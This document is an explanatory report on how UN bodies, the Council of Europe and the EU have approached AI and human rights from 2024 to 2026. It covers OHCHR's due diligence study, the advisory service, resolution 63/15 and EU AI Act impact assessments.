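*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, draws on more than 75 written submissions about governments and companies that use AI they did not develop. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts, concluded that these buyers remain responsible for respecting human rights. It concentrated on AI designed for specific tasks, so its findings apply better to a fraud detector than to a general-purpose chatbot.

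Government buyers often cannot judge the AI systems they are buying. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, quotes the experts' finding that officials have "little space and time" to question suppliers' claims. He argues that governments cannot regulate AI through purchasing unless they invest in people who can assess those claims. This is a serious objection to due diligence in general, because a ministry without technical staff can complete every step and still miss a fault in the system.

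One of the Working Group's proposals would reduce the damage by shifting the burden of proof to AI providers. The proposal appears in GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a record of the presentation to the Human Rights Council. At present, a rejected job applicant may have to prove that a program discriminated without being able to examine it. Under the proposal, the provider would have to show that the program did not discriminate.

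### OHCHR's 2026 report on states

OHCHR turned its attention to governments in a study published on 18 June 2026. The UN Human Rights Council had requested the study in *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote. García Salamanca points out in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the study treats due diligence as an obligation of states under general international law, as well as a tool for companies.

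Due diligence has a slightly different meaning in that body of law. A state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, including harm by private companies, but it doesn't break the law every time harm occurs. A government that never checked its welfare software could be at fault, while one that tested it properly and missed an obscure error might not be.

OHCHR recommends more demanding measures for states than its draft contained for UN agencies. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, it wants governments to keep public registers of the AI systems they use. If a welfare ministry bought the ranking software used in the refugee camp to decide whose claims to handle first, a claimant could learn from the register that software was involved, which she would need to know before complaining about it.

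The ministry would also need an independent impact assessment, which OHCHR wants governments to publish. OHCHR also recommends independent audits and monitoring of how systems perform in real use, according to CADE's longer summary. These proposals address several of Access Now's complaints about the UN guidance, but only for governments. Formal reporting is still optional for UN agencies in UNHCR's summary of the later guidance, so OHCHR is asking ministries to be more open than the UN requires its own agencies to be.

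If the software put a claimant at the back of the queue, she should be able to contest the decision and have a person review it. OHCHR also calls for meaningful human oversight. An official who approves 400 rankings a day with a single click provides very little oversight, so the ministry would have to give staff enough time, information and authority to disagree with the software. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR also wants states to remove legal barriers such as excessive trade-secret claims, which companies can use to withhold evidence from people who challenge a decision.

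The study also deals with harm that builds up across several systems. A woman might wait slightly longer for welfare, score a few points lower for housing and lose a place on a training course, each time because software treats her neighbourhood as a risk. Assessors looking at any one system could find the effect too small to matter. OHCHR therefore wants due diligence to cover harm to groups and cumulative harm, although a ministry could do this only with data from other departments.

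OHCHR says that a government that cannot effectively reduce the risks should refrain from using the system or prohibit that use. It applies this particularly to policing, border control, migration, welfare and the military. This advice is firmer than telling a UN agency to "consider" stopping, but governments will disagree about when a risk is low enough.

OHCHR also wants regulation to cover the whole supply chain. The ministry's software might depend on one company's AI model, a second company's data and a third company's servers, and each could blame the others when a claimant loses her benefits. The UN guidance already gives each party its own responsibility, which another party's actions do not remove.

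## What did the 2024 report he presented ask for, and what has been done?

OHCHR made four recommendations in the mapping report that Campbell presented in July 2024. They were mostly about making the UN better at giving help, and OHCHR didn't ask any state to pass an AI law. It asked more of governments in its 2026 study of due diligence. OHCHR has now set up the advisory service it wanted, but a shortage of money has weakened the UN's human rights work as a whole. States have adopted several new texts on AI and human rights, most of them non-binding.

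### Three gaps and four recommendations

Geneva Centre lists three gaps from the presentation. UN bodies coordinated badly, so their work on the same technology could overlap or conflict. Their documents were hard to find because they were scattered across several databases and websites with poor search functions. Governments and companies also had no clear way to ask for detailed advice, for instance on a draft law or a large digital infrastructure project.

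The lack of advice is probably the most serious of these. A ministry drafting rules on facial recognition can manage with a bad search engine if an expert reads the draft and points out that one clause lets the police scan any crowd.

OHCHR recommended giving the UN's human rights bodies more capacity, especially to guide states and companies. It also proposed a service within OHCHR to answer requests for advice, as the Secretary-General had already suggested. Its remaining recommendations were to hold broad discussions on coordination and to fund a single digital hub for all the UN's human rights work on technology.

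All this follows from OHCHR's view that the rules exist but governments fail to carry them out. But advice only helps a government that wants to comply, and one that buys spyware to read journalists' messages usually knows it is breaking the rules.

### How states responded in July 2024

Fifty-three delegations spoke in the debate, some for large groups of countries. The Geneva Centre records broad support for a human rights-based approach and no outright attack on the report. The groups differed in what they stressed.

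The European Union wanted a human rights-based approach to the whole AI lifecycle, and a role for companies and civil society alongside states in governing the internet. South Korea, speaking for 52 countries, called on states to apply human rights safeguards better when they use new technologies themselves. Costa Rica demanded a moratorium on all spyware until safeguards exist. Finland gave its speaking time to a youth delegate. In *Interactive dialogue on new and emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence*, the delegate, Pättikangas (2024), called for digital rights to be recognized as human rights and raised online harassment.

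Qatar, speaking for the Gulf states, directly supported the advisory service by agreeing that the UN needed money to advise governments on aligning technology with human rights. The Gulf states are not known for limiting surveillance, so their support suggests that they did not see the service as a threat.

China, on behalf of another group, spoke about women's participation in AI governance, non-discrimination, and financial and technical support for developing countries. Geneva Centre's summary of this statement includes nothing about limits on what a state may do with AI. A year earlier, when the Council adopted the resolution that requested the mapping report, China and India dissociated themselves from the resolution, according to SpaceDaily. A state does this to distance itself from a text without blocking it.

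### The advisory service

States gave the service political backing in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted two months after the debate. They acknowledged OHCHR's efforts to offer governments, companies and others expert advice on human rights and technology on request. They also called on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments.

The Compact says that OHCHR should provide this advice within "existing and voluntary resources". States welcomed the service but promised it no new money from the UN's regular budget, so OHCHR has to use funds it already has or find donors.

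The service was running by July 2026, when Volker Türk said it aimed to help states and others govern AI in line with their human rights responsibilities. Little public information exists about whom it has advised. Iverna McGowan, an adviser on technology and human rights at OHCHR, told UNRIC that it serves a wide range of stakeholders. She also said OHCHR had testified before Brazil's parliament during debate on the country's AI bill and had written ten recommendations to help states regulate AI.

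The Brazilian testimony is the kind of help OHCHR had in mind in 2024, since legislators could still change the bill. McGowan did not say whether the advisory service organised it, what OHCHR recommended, or whether legislators amended the bill as a result. The testimony is therefore evidence of demand for the advice, but not of its effect.

Campbell's known part in the service is limited to presenting the report that recommended it.

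### Less money and more forums

The recommendation to increase capacity has fared worst. In June 2025, Türk wrote to the President of the Human Rights Council that OHCHR could not deliver some of the work the Council had ordered for 2025 or 2026, because the UN was short of cash. The Council adopted a decision expressing concern about the letter, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty-ninth regular session* (2025). By October 2026, cuts to reporting and resources were affecting about a quarter of the Council's independent experts and working groups on particular themes, according to a civil society statement in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026). These experts wrote many of the reports that OHCHR counted in its survey.

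OHCHR has made some progress on access to information. In July 2026, Türk announced the Human Rights Data Exchange, an open service with evidence of where rights are under threat and what to do about it. This is useful but not clearly the hub OHCHR asked for in 2024. A lawyer who wants to know what the UN has said about welfare algorithms needs a good library of UN documents more than data on violations.

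Coordination has probably become harder because there is more to coordinate. Under the Global Digital Compact, states created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss policy. The Human Rights Council has also become busier. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that countries were bringing "competing proposals" on AI when the Council's September 2026 session opened.

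### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Civil society groups had concerns about the two new bodies before they were set up. In June 2025, Global Partners Digital, a group that works on digital policy, complained that the draft rules contained no clear links to OHCHR, to the Council's independent experts or to its regular reviews of each country's record. The group's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) also criticised negotiators for leaving out military AI and for limiting non-governmental participants to a single plenary segment. An AI system that identifies faces for an army can do the same for the police, so excluding military uses can also prevent the bodies from addressing some civilian harms.

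The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was somewhat better than this draft. It included a session on human rights, transparency and human oversight, prepared by OHCHR and the World Bank. Spain's digital minister chaired it with Linda Bonyo, founder of the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub. Bonyo pointed out that civil society groups had few resources and that some participants from the global South had struggled to get visas.

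The United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* contains an automatic transcript of the first part. Türk compared AI with medicines, which go through years of trials before they reach the market, and asked why anyone still debated whether to regulate AI. He also wanted an identified person to oversee each AI system, with the independence and power to stop it.

Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, repeated the argument that states already have the necessary principles but fail to implement them. Morocco's minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, disagreed in part. Existing rights seemed insufficient to her because a child may not notice that an algorithm is manipulating them, and the effect is hard to measure. She cited Chile's earlier work on legal protection against cognitive manipulation. Her objection is a good one, because a court can order a remedy only if someone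 can show that harm occurred, and better implementation of the law won't help much if the harm is this hard to prove.

Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law made more concrete proposals in *Human Rights and AI Governance* (Lampell, 2026): bans or moratoria on AI uses that cannot comply with human rights, a right to contest harmful decisions, and an international certificate that governments would require for any AI system they buy. Certification could ease ministries' shortage of technical staff, since each buyer would no longer have to test every product itself. It would also give a lot of power to whoever issues the certificates.

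The organisers designed the session to produce ideas for the co-chairs' summary, not binding commitments, but the Secretary-General announced several initiatives at the Dialogue, including a child safety pledge, a Global Fund for AI and a network for building countries' AI skills. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) see the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel as signs of growing agreement on human rights-based governance. Their organisation had proposed such a panel to the UN, so they are not neutral judges of it. The agreement also looks weaker when measured only by what governments must now do differently.

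### Resolution 63/15

The Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. Yuval Shany writes in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that this was the Council's first detailed resolution about AI alone, though it had adopted resolutions on digital technologies, including AI, in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026) less precisely called it the Council's first resolution on the issue.

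Bangladesh and other states from the global South led the negotiations, and thirteen states from four regions sponsored the text. Their influence shows in the resolution's insistence that technical capacity should not be concentrated in a few hands, which Velez (2026) notes in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, written for the International Commission of Jurists. The resolution also covers technology transfer, access to open models, and languages for which developers have little training data.

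In the long preamble, the Council lists rights that AI may harm, including privacy, non-discrimination, free expression and participation in public affairs. It also calls for due diligence, impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies. In the 23 operative paragraphs, where it makes its requests, the Council reaffirms that international law applies to the design, use and governance of AI. It asks states to consider human rights when they write their AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, while allowing for national contexts and capacities.

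Phrases like these probably helped the sponsors avoid a vote, but they leave governments a lot of discretion. A state could say that its police need facial recognition, that its national context is difficult, and that an internal code of conduct is an appropriate measure. Shany welcomed the resolution but wrote that it "falls short in several ways".

In a statement published by ISHR, civil society groups said the resolution does not deal sufficiently with AI surveillance or with the freedoms of assembly and association, and should have covered harm to marginalised groups in more detail. The gap on surveillance matters because governments themselves do the harm in this area, and existing human rights law is clearest there. The groups welcomed the sections on economic and social rights and on the environment.

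States took different approaches to the subject in two other resolutions that autumn. On 5 October, the Council adopted a Chinese proposal on accessibility for disabled and older people, among others. According to Global Times' *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026), the Council asked countries to put innovation, openness, fairness and safety first when they develop digital technologies. Global Times is a state newspaper, and its report quotes only supporters. In November, UN member states adopted a Norwegian proposal on human rights defenders and new technologies, which ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) described as a landmark. The resolution may fill part of the gap on surveillance, at least for activists.

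### Governments that resist

The United States has opposed UN involvement most openly. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, the United States voted against the appointment of the Scientific Panel's members. This opposition is a serious problem for OHCHR's approach because many of the companies that would need to change their behaviour are American.

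China and the G77, a large coalition of developing countries, raised a different objection during the 2025 negotiations. According to GPD, they could not support the draft rules for the Panel and the Dialogue because they wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies. They also wanted member states to be in charge, with little room for other participants. A government can hold this view and still regulate AI strictly at home. But people harmed by a state often rely on outside groups to raise their cases, so those cases are less likely to come up in a forum that only states control.

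### The Council of Europe's convention

Binding law on AI and human rights has advanced furthest in Europe. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join the convention.

| Text | Legal force | What it means for a company |
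|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | Not binding | States ask it to carry out due diligence |
| Resolution 63/15 | Not binding | No direct obligation |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Depends on how each state chooses to regulate it |
| EU AI Act | Binding in EU countries | Direct obligations, with fines for many breaches |

The signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but signing does not make them parties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Apparently none did so in the first year. The United States signed under President Biden, and the current administration seems very unlikely to ratify.

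Parties to the convention must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, provide remedies, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These obligations cover public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The rules for a bank's software could therefore differ a great deal between two countries that have both ratified the convention.

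The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also has no court of its own. Someone in a member state can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the older European Convention on Human Rights, which has no provisions specific to AI.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

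The EU AI Act is much more specific. Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. This applies to public bodies and private providers of public services, for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as welfare, education and policing. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

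A private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to do one, unless it provides a public service. Its hiring software still counts as high-risk, so other parts of the Act apply. The employer will also usually need to do a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. That assessment covers the risks to applicants' rights from processing their personal data.

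Article 27 requires the organisation to describe how it will use the system and for how long, who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The organisation then reports the results to a regulator. This is close to the identification step in due diligence. But the organisation assesses itself, whereas OHCHR has asked states for independent assessments. Article 27 also does not oblige the organisation to consult the people affected or to abandon the system if the risks are severe.

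In 2024, Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* described the Act and the Council of Europe's convention as only "seemingly grounded in the human rights framework". This is too harsh on the Act in one respect, because article 27 gives public bodies a specific task that none of the UN texts gives them.

They do not have to do this assessment yet. The EU postponed the obligation from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, after industry and several governments complained that technical standards were not ready. The exception is police, whom the Act already requires to complete an assessment before using live facial recognition in public. A welfare office that introduces a fraud detector in early 2027 may have to do a narrower assessment under data protection law, but it will not yet have to do the one in the AI Act.
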